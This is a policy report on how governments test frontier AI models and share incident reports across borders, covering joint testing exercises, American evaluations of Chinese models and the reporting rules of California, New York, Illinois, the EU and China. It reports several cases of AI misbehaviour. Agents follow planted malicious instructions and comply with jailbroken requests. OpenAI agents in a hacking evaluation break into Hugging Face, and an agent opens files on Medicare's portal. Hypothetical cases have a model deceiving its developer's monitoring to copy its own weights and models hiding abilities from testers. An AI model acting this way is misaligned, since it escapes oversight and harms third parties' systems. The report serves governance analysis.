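Most government testers of frontier models belong to a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced this in *Efforts to share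 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

China is not a member of the network, which can still test Chinese models whose weights are public and has run tests in Mandarin and Cantonese. But Chinese testers haven't helped find out why two laboratories' results disagree, so nobody has checked their methods against the members' in the same way.

The network has published three joint exercises:

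| Exercise | Models | Languages | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance across languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Safeguards on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking |
| July 2025 | Six roles filled by anonymised models, A to F | 9, in the fraud and data-leak tests | Agents that might leak data or assist fraud; hacking |

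The first exercise was deliberately easy. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, they traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to the limits they set on the length of the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

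The reading test exposed a difference in judgement. The US institute refined its instructions and asked the model to reason first, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and the UK 73.3 with basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong. The US score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the UK score is closer to what a casual user would get. For a dangerous capability, the score with refined instructions is usually more relevant, because a determined attacker will also refine them. The three institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different setups, so that readers could at least see how much this effort affects the result.

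For the second exercise, members translated questions into ten languages and produced 6,000 new prompts. A language model graded the answers, and human experts then reviewed them in the languages they knew. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but that the experts found mistakes in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The experts also disagreed with each other about which answers were acceptable, even within one language and with detailed grading guides.

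The hacking part of that exercise went more smoothly. The UK ran Mistral Large on 40 tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each task in each language, for a total of 800 samples. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. Members had agreed on the instructions beforehand and used the same British software, so they did not have to reconcile their methods afterwards.

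UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, in which the models acted as agents. They had about 1,200 software tools and roughly 1,500 tasks in which they might leak sensitive information or assist a fraud. The better model behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language, and the other in about 35%. In an earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but it doesn't prove it, because the tasks and models were different.

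Grading the agents was also hard. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If one country used human graders and another used a model, the second country would probably rate the same agent as safer.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They started from the same settings and then changed one at a time. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but raising the randomness of the output made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The tests may therefore have understated what these models can do, although a stronger model could have worked around the faults.

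UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants in this exercise, though it helped lead the first and analyse the second. The United States is still a member of the network. Members later met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first common guidance on good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring rules comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and keeping logs. It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

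This is an early form of shared procedure, but it only advises testers. The exercises also involved openly available or anonymised models and mostly public questions, and the 2025 paper warned readers not to treat its results as a judgement on whether any model was fit for release. It would be harder to jointly test whether an unreleased model could help with a virus, because the members would have to share dangerous questions and a company's secrets. Canada's institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding weapons-related questions and successful jailbreaks. That is sensible, but a government deciding whether to trust a foreign result would want to see the withheld material.

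### Who tests and on what terms

CAISI's testing agreements with five American developers are voluntary, and outsiders know little about their terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the three agreements from May 2026 a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed its web page about those three that month without explanation.

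The executive order of June 2026 set up a separate process for hacking ability and gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and help officials choose which trusted partners get early access to the model. The order limits the government's own access to 30 days. A draft from May had set the limit at 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had wanted 14.

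The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build the classified tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that CISA can do this, because the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

CAISI has also had a turbulent year. The White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a public letter to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause was short or incomplete, because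 NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July. But an ally that planned to rely on American reports would have learned that the White House can stop them at any time.

Transformer, which argues for a stronger American agency, contrasts CAISI's position with that of UK AISI, the British government's main office for frontier AI. But UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, since Parliament has passed no law requiring them to submit models.

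The EU comes closest to compulsory outside testing. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but lets them do it internally. The Code of Practice goes further and, according to METR, says signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. The evaluators should get enough computing power and, where it is secure, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access, or about four weeks. The American period is similar, at 30 days, but it is a maximum, and developers can decline to offer it.

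The Code lets developers skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. Companies still complained that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the relevant working group, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

American states have mostly let developers evaluate their own models. Legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation from both New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. California's legislators had added the requirement only in July 2025, a month after Governor Newsom's expert report proposed outside evaluations. Large developers in both states now only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

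CSIS attributes these retreats to industry opposition and to a lack of agreement on how outside evaluation should work, but it doesn't document which objection persuaded legislators. Some of the companies' worries were reasonable, because few outsiders can competently test for bioweapons risks and every extra person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU dealt with the shortage of evaluators by writing an exception, and California could have done the same.

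Illinois kept an outside check, a yearly audit, which CSIS groups with the rules on evaluation. According to METR's reading of the statute, the audit checks only procedure. The auditor must understand frontier safety and have no financial stake in the developer, but doesn't have to test a model. A developer could therefore pass with a dangerous model if its framework committed it to very little. The audit would still catch a company that broke strong commitments. A foreign regulator could use it for that purpose, but not as a substitute for testing what the model can do.

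In China, the Shanghai AI Lab has applied the framework it wrote with Concordia AI to recent Chinese and Western models, covering risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI also publishes its own comparisons of models' dangerous capabilities. This work looks much like Western evaluation, but no Chinese law requires developers to take part. The official tests, run by or for regulators, are mostly about content. In July 2026 the authorities began building a national safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

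Chinese companies publish few results from their own safety tests. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine large Chinese developers. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published by the time of release. The study counted only results for the specific model, not general statements about safe training or results for a sister model. Companies may well run tests they don't publish, as SemiAnalysis stressed, but those tests are of no use to a foreign government.

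### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of reports on Chinese models, partly because Trump's *AI Action Plan* told it to. The first covered three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and compared them with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that:

- the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking;
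- agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work;
- with a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro focused on ability and cost. CAISI combined results from nine benchmarks in five fields using a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

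V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, but found that it was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

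CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, similar in overall ability to a model released six months earlier and similar in hacking ability to one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards, so CAISI supplied information that nobody else had.

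Whether this is neutral measurement is disputed. Announcing the first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also treats Chinese models mainly as a strategic threat and compares them to Huawei's network equipment. The committee warns that the models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, so anyone who accepts the warning has little reason to be reassured by a good test result.

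Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (September 2026) republished a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and hijacked agents. In an introduction, a Chinese editor dismissed such security threats as arguments for suppressing China. CAISI already tests for both weaknesses, so Beijing could see its tests as containment even if Washington sees them as a safety measure.

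CAISI's evaluation methods are better than the rhetoric around them. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for errors. It also reported findings that favoured Chinese models, including V4 Pro's price and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which was probably better than that of other open-weight models.

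The comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai might use in its commercial service. CAISI acknowledged that testing through Z.ai's service might have given different results. Its method is a fair measure of what a criminal could do with weights that anyone can download, but it doesn't reliably show whether Z.ai is a more careless company than Anthropic.

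The reports also turn safety research into a way of ranking countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Some of the people Qian met in Washington wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, but none could say how big. If they don't know how big a lead would be enough, measuring the gap more accurately won't make a slowdown much easier to agree on.

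CAISI's recent reports no longer include results on censorship and propaganda, a politically charged subject. The assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, has no section on them. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, describes this as a dangerous gap. But censorship lies outside safety in the narrow sense, and a report limited to hacking, biology and security would be easier for other governments to use, including some that don't want to take sides between Washington and Beijing.

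### Testing together without relying on each other

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the closest two governments have come to sharing a result. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, so other governments had a few days' warning before anyone could download it. The two bodies found that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking, but could attack small, weakly defended networks, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

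Both governments took part in this test, though, so neither had to accept a result it hadn't helped produce. None of the agreements, exercises or laws described above includes a case of one government accepting another's result in place of its own test. The network's members therefore share evaluation procedures only in part, and they do not rely on each other's results.

The EU is probably the most likely place for that to change. Signatories of the Code must describe any outside evaluation in the report they send to the AI Office before release. A developer could presumably include a test by CAISI or UK AISI, and the AI Office would have to decide how much weight to give it. It could check a sample, as aviation authorities do, by rerunning some of the tasks with the other institute's code and comparing the logs. The network's guidance on settings and record-keeping would make this fairly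 easy for public benchmarks.

Results from the classified hacking tests under the June order would be much harder for other governments to check. If the National Security Agency told the European AI Office only that a model fell below its threshold, the office could not rerun the tasks or compare scores. Close intelligence allies might accept such a verdict, as they do on other subjects. China could not expect to see the tests, partly because people can learn about hacking by reading a good hacking test.

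## Incident reporting across borders

Governments learn what AI models do after testing mostly from reports of things that went wrong. These reports should be easier to share than test results, because a regulator in Canberra doesn't have to trust California's testing methods to act on news that an AI agent has entered an Australian computer system. But the news reaches Canberra only if somebody notices the intrusion, the law counts it as an incident, the developer reports it, and the regulator that receives the report passes it on.

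### From detection to a warning abroad

The developer is usually best placed to notice an incident because it has records of what its models did. But early signs are often scattered and soon overwritten, so the European Commission wants companies to keep records continuously, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Others can notice incidents too. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to tell customers and users how to report problems. In California, members of the public can use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

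The developer then has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. European developers have some room for interpretation, since Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. But according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it.

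When a deadline starts can matter as much as its length. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, which the law doesn't define. New York gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Suppose an engineer finds good evidence on a Monday that an out-of-control agent has injured someone, and the company confirms it three weeks later. In New York, the report would be due by the Thursday after the engineer's find. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and report 36 days after the engineer's find.

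The first report to an American state can be very short. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may choose to send more information later. Under the Code, by contrast, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. According to METR, the reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures.

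The public will see little of what developers report. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of required reports, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. New York's annual reports start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois's start a year later. The EU's AI Office doesn't seem to have published any figures either, so nobody outside these offices knows how many incidents developers have reported. The summaries may also be vague, because SB 53 covers so few companies that a detailed description of an incident could identify the one responsible.

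Officials in California and Illinois may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither state's law mentions foreign governments. New York's regulator may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include foreign ones. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists severity, continuing risk and the need to coordinate among the factors the regulator can consider. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

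All of these provisions allow sharing but do not require it. Governments can still warn each other directly, but a country that wanted to rely on California's incident reports has no right to see them. Several jurisdictions share the practice of requiring incident reports, but they do not rely on each other's reports.

### Definitions, deadlines and recipients

The table compares the frontier laws with the closest Korean and Chinese rules. China's are general cybersecurity rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, put into force in November 2025.

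| Rules | What developers or operators must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control causing death or bodily injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
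| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Department of Financial Services; 24-hour cases as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; 24-hour cases as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
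| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No fixed list; developers report on their system for handling safety incidents | None for individual incidents | Science ministry |
| South Korea's Network Act | Hacking of an online service provider | 24 hours | Science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency |
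| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incidents that are at least "relatively major", such as a leak of over 1 million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police |

In the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the 72-hour deadline runs only from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Unlike New York's deadline, it doesn't mention a determination by the developer. This should make little difference in practice, because a developer that has determined that an incident occurred already has grounds to believe it.

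The fourth item in California's definition is narrower than the table shows. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only one of the four items that does not require anyone to have been harmed.

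Otherwise, American developers mostly have to report incidents in which someone is hurt. Gluck's comparison includes loss of property in the item on loss of control, but the statute counts only death and bodily injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in any of the three states, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Damage above $1 billion would reach the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Code requires a report for serious harm to property and sets no minimum dollar amount.

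China's rules set the shortest reporting deadlines, but they cover damage to networks and data, whatever the cause, so a fire in a data centre could qualify. If a chatbot gave someone accurate instructions for making a nerve agent while its servers worked normally, the operator would not have to report it under these rules, though it might under China's content rules.

### An invented case: stolen weights

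On 1 March 2027, a large Californian developer discovers that hackers have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Nobody has been hurt. On 1 September, a man follows the stolen model's instructions for making a toxic gas, and a neighbour dies. On 20 September, the police show the developer convincing evidence that its model was involved.

Assume that the developer has signed the Code of Practice and operates in every jurisdiction in the table. Its reports would be due as follows:

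| Rules | After it discovers the theft | After it learns of the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 6 March | 30 September |
| California | No report | 5 October |
| New York and Illinois | No report | 23 September |
| South Korea | 2 March, if the hack affected its Korean service | No new report |
| China | Within 4 hours on 1 March, if the hack affected its Chinese operations and was serious enough | No new report |

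The Code clearly covers the theft. METR puts the removal of model weights in the five-day category, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the theft remained unresolved, the AI Office would receive at least six updates before the neighbour died. But a developer that hadn't signed the Code might dispute the duty to report, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the definition doesn't mention stolen weights.

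The state laws, by contrast, clearly don't require a report. They cover weight theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer wouldn't have to tell any state official in March, even if it knew that a criminal gang had the model. The theft might show that the developer had ignored the security practices in its own safety framework. California could fine the developer for that, but the developer still wouldn't have to report the theft.

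The 24-hour rule doesn't obviously help. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. If the thieves announced in March that they planned to use the model in an attack, the developer would have good reason to call the police, but none of the three laws, read literally, would require the call. A California court might read the rule more broadly, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

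None of the state laws expressly addresses an injury that comes months later. The most natural reading is that the theft becomes reportable when the neighbour dies, and that the deadline starts once the developer learns enough about the connection. The developer's lawyers could reply that the man's decision, not the theft, caused the death. The laws don't specify how direct the connection must be.

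The developer may never learn of the death. The man ran the model on his own computer, so the developer has no record of his questions, and the police may not find out which model he used. Officials might therefore never hear of the theft under the American rules, even though it led to a death, whereas the AI Office would have known about it since March under the Code.

The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 uses a wider definition of an incident. There, theft of model weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, which arguably describes the stolen weights themselves. But this definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and doesn't extend what the company must report.

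If the model deceived its developer's monitoring to copy its own weights, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the three states would require a report even if no one was injured.

There is a reasonable case for some limit on reporting, because "unauthorised access" could include an employee who opens the wrong file, and a regulator gains little from reading about every such mistake. Legislators could keep the injury condition for access and drop it for theft. That would bring the American rules closer to the Code and tell officials about a theft in time to respond, for example by warning hospitals or looking for the thieves.

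### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. No public evidence suggests that the intrusion injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the law's item on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. Escaping from a test environment could count as subverting the developer's controls, but OpenAI would also have to conclude that the agents used deception and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive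 its developer, and this one tested hacking. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

OpenAI has also signed the Code. A break-in at another company plausibly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it does, and OpenAI sold the model in the EU or planned to, a report to the AI Office was due by 25 July. The AI Office couldn't enforce the duty until 2 August. California keeps its incident reports confidential and the AI Office hasn't published any, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported to either.

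Neither SB 53 nor the Code required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. Data-breach laws wouldn't normally have required it either, because they place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Hugging Face could therefore have legal duties to warn its users about the break-in, even though OpenAI, whose agents broke in, had no specific duty to warn Hugging Face.

The Australian case shows the same gap between countries. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

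No law in the table required anyone to tell Australia. The incident probably didn't count under SB 53, because opening files doesn't injure anyone, and even if it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office. Under the Code, a developer might have had to report a cybersecurity breach or serious harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, but only to the AI Office in Brussels. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, because the "appropriate" authority could conceivably be a foreign one, but it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

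Australian privacy law requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a data breach is likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on whoever holds the data. The agency behind the portal couldn't notify patients about an intrusion it didn't know about.

Whether a stricter deadline would have helped depends on when the agent's developer found out. If the developer knew in June, a duty to tell the system's owner within 72 hours would have brought the news to Australia before the end of the month. If it found out only in September, no deadline that starts on discovery would have helped, and it needed better monitoring instead.

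Legislators could fairly easily require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner, wherever the owner is. Police sometimes want to delay a notice while they investigate, and data-breach laws already allow such delays at their request. Developers might also object that they would be handing evidence to a potential plaintiff. That objection is harder to answer, because the owner may well have a good claim, but it doesn't seem to justify telling the victim last.

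### The OECD and G7 formats

If regulators wanted to exchange reports, a common format would make it easier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed one in February 2025 in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover what happened and when, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, which economic sector was involved, and what the AI system was doing.

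The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The stolen weights would count as a hazard in March and as part of an incident in September. The only equivalent way for American developers to report a hazard is the item on deception.

Governments can use the framework, but none of the laws in the table requires it. The OECD designed it partly for its own public monitor of AI incidents, which collects cases from news reports. The European Commission has said it aims to align its guidance on high-risk AI systems with the framework. That guidance covers products such as medical software and hiring tools, but not the Code's reports on frontier models.

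A regulator could fill in only a small part of the OECD's form from a Californian report. The date and short statement would fit easily, but a developer could complete California's report without saying how severe the harm was, who suffered it or which sector it affected. The reasons why an event meets California's legal definition would mean little to a regulator in Japan. European reports under the Code describe the harm and the chain of events in some detail, so a regulator could use one to fill in much of the OECD's form.

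Even with identical forms, developers would still have to report different events in different jurisdictions, which is the larger problem. If California adopted all 29 criteria, a developer would still not have to report a theft of model weights that injured no one. Legislators would have to agree on at least a few events that must be reported everywhere. Weight theft would be a good candidate because stolen weights can reach any country.

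In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Among other things, it asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report how they follow the code by filling in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

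The questionnaire asks how an organisation manages risks and handles incidents in general. A developer could describe its procedures well and still not report a theft the following month. The answers therefore overlap with the safety frameworks that American states require, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but they have little in common with the reports that a regulator needs after an incident.

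Developers also share some information among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer could tell its competitors about a theft of model weights that it doesn't have to report to California. How the companies use the agreement is unclear.

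### Why developers may not report

A developer that reports an incident faces questions, bad publicity and possibly lawsuits. If it stays silent, it has a fair chance of not being found out. Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue puts the chance of discovery at 20%. California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000. Losing one large customer could easily cost more. In the EU, where the maximum for such a company is $90 million, the expected fine is at most $18 million.

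These sums leave out the damage to the company's reputation if a cover-up came to light, which could be considerable. They also assume that the developer knows about the incident. Most deadlines start only when the developer has some form of knowledge, so a developer can also avoid reporting by not looking closely for incidents. New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief standard makes it risky to delay an investigation once a company has the evidence, but doesn't affect a company that never collected any. The Code goes further by requiring developers to track and document incidents as well as report them.

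Confidentiality gives developers one less reason not to report incidents. California and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and their officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. But outside researchers and other developers with the same weakness can't learn from confidential reports.

Regulators can also promise not to treat a report as a confession. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as notifying a breach under European data-protection law doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. But act legal adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. China's rules are more concrete. An operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none, while one that conceals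 an incident with serious consequences faces a heavier one.

American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, so nobody can use it to escape responsibility for a crash. Its main benefit is information about near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

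A scheme like this could suit frontier AI, where most useful warnings probably come before anyone is hurt. Strategic Foresight Group's proposed exchange would include near misses for the same reason. But aviation has many thousands of pilots, so a report rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a body that received a report about an agent escaping from a very large hacking evaluation could probably guess whose agent it was. Anonymity would therefore protect AI developers less than a firm promise of leniency would.

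Employees can report incidents that a developer doesn't, and the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would cover someone who revealed that their company had failed to report one. METR notes that one of Illinois's provisions doesn't specify who may receive a disclosure, so it might protect someone who went to the press. New York's act has no such protections, so its shorter deadline may be harder to enforce unless the employee can rely on another law.

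Illinois's outside audits will be only a limited check on incident reporting. Auditors must check compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. They will see how a developer promised to identify and respond to incidents, and could notice if it broke that promise, but the act doesn't directly require them to look for incidents that the developer should have reported. Legislators could add that requirement in one sentence, and auditors would already have access to most of the records they needed.

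## Which safety work rival states can share

Suppose a Chinese laboratory found that a common training method caused models to hide dangerous abilities from testers. If it told American developers, they could fix the fault, and people in China would be less likely to be harmed by an American model's failure. But the warning would also help American companies, which already build the most capable models. China would therefore have a reason to say nothing, even though both governments want to avoid accidents.

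### When a partner gains more

Political scientists disagree about why states fail to cooperate when all of them would benefit. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane emphasised the fear of cheating. No world government enforces promises between states, so each state fears that the others will break theirs. The institutionalists argued that international institutions could reduce that fear by making states deal with each other repeatedly and by exposing the ones that cheat.

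Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that a state might refuse even an honest bargain. Today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy, so a state cares whether its partner gains more than it does. He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state presumably cooperates if U is positive. Grieco thought k was positive even between allies, though lower than between adversaries.

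Suppose the United States is deciding whether to share a hazard warning and a method for testing models. It gains something from sharing either one, because an accident abroad could harm Americans. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

| What the United States could share | Partner | V | W | k | U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard warning | Rival | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 − 2(6 − 5) = 3 | Share |
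| Testing method | Rival | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 − 2(5 − 2) = −4 | Withhold |
| Testing method | Ally | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 − 0.5(5 − 2) = 0.5 | Share |

The rival gains only slightly more than the United States from the warning but much more from the testing method, perhaps because its developers could use the method to improve their models as well as test them. When the partner gains more, U is positive only if k is less than V/(W − V). That limit is 5 for the warning and about 0.67 for the testing method. The United States would therefore share the warning with almost any state, but the method only with friendly ones.

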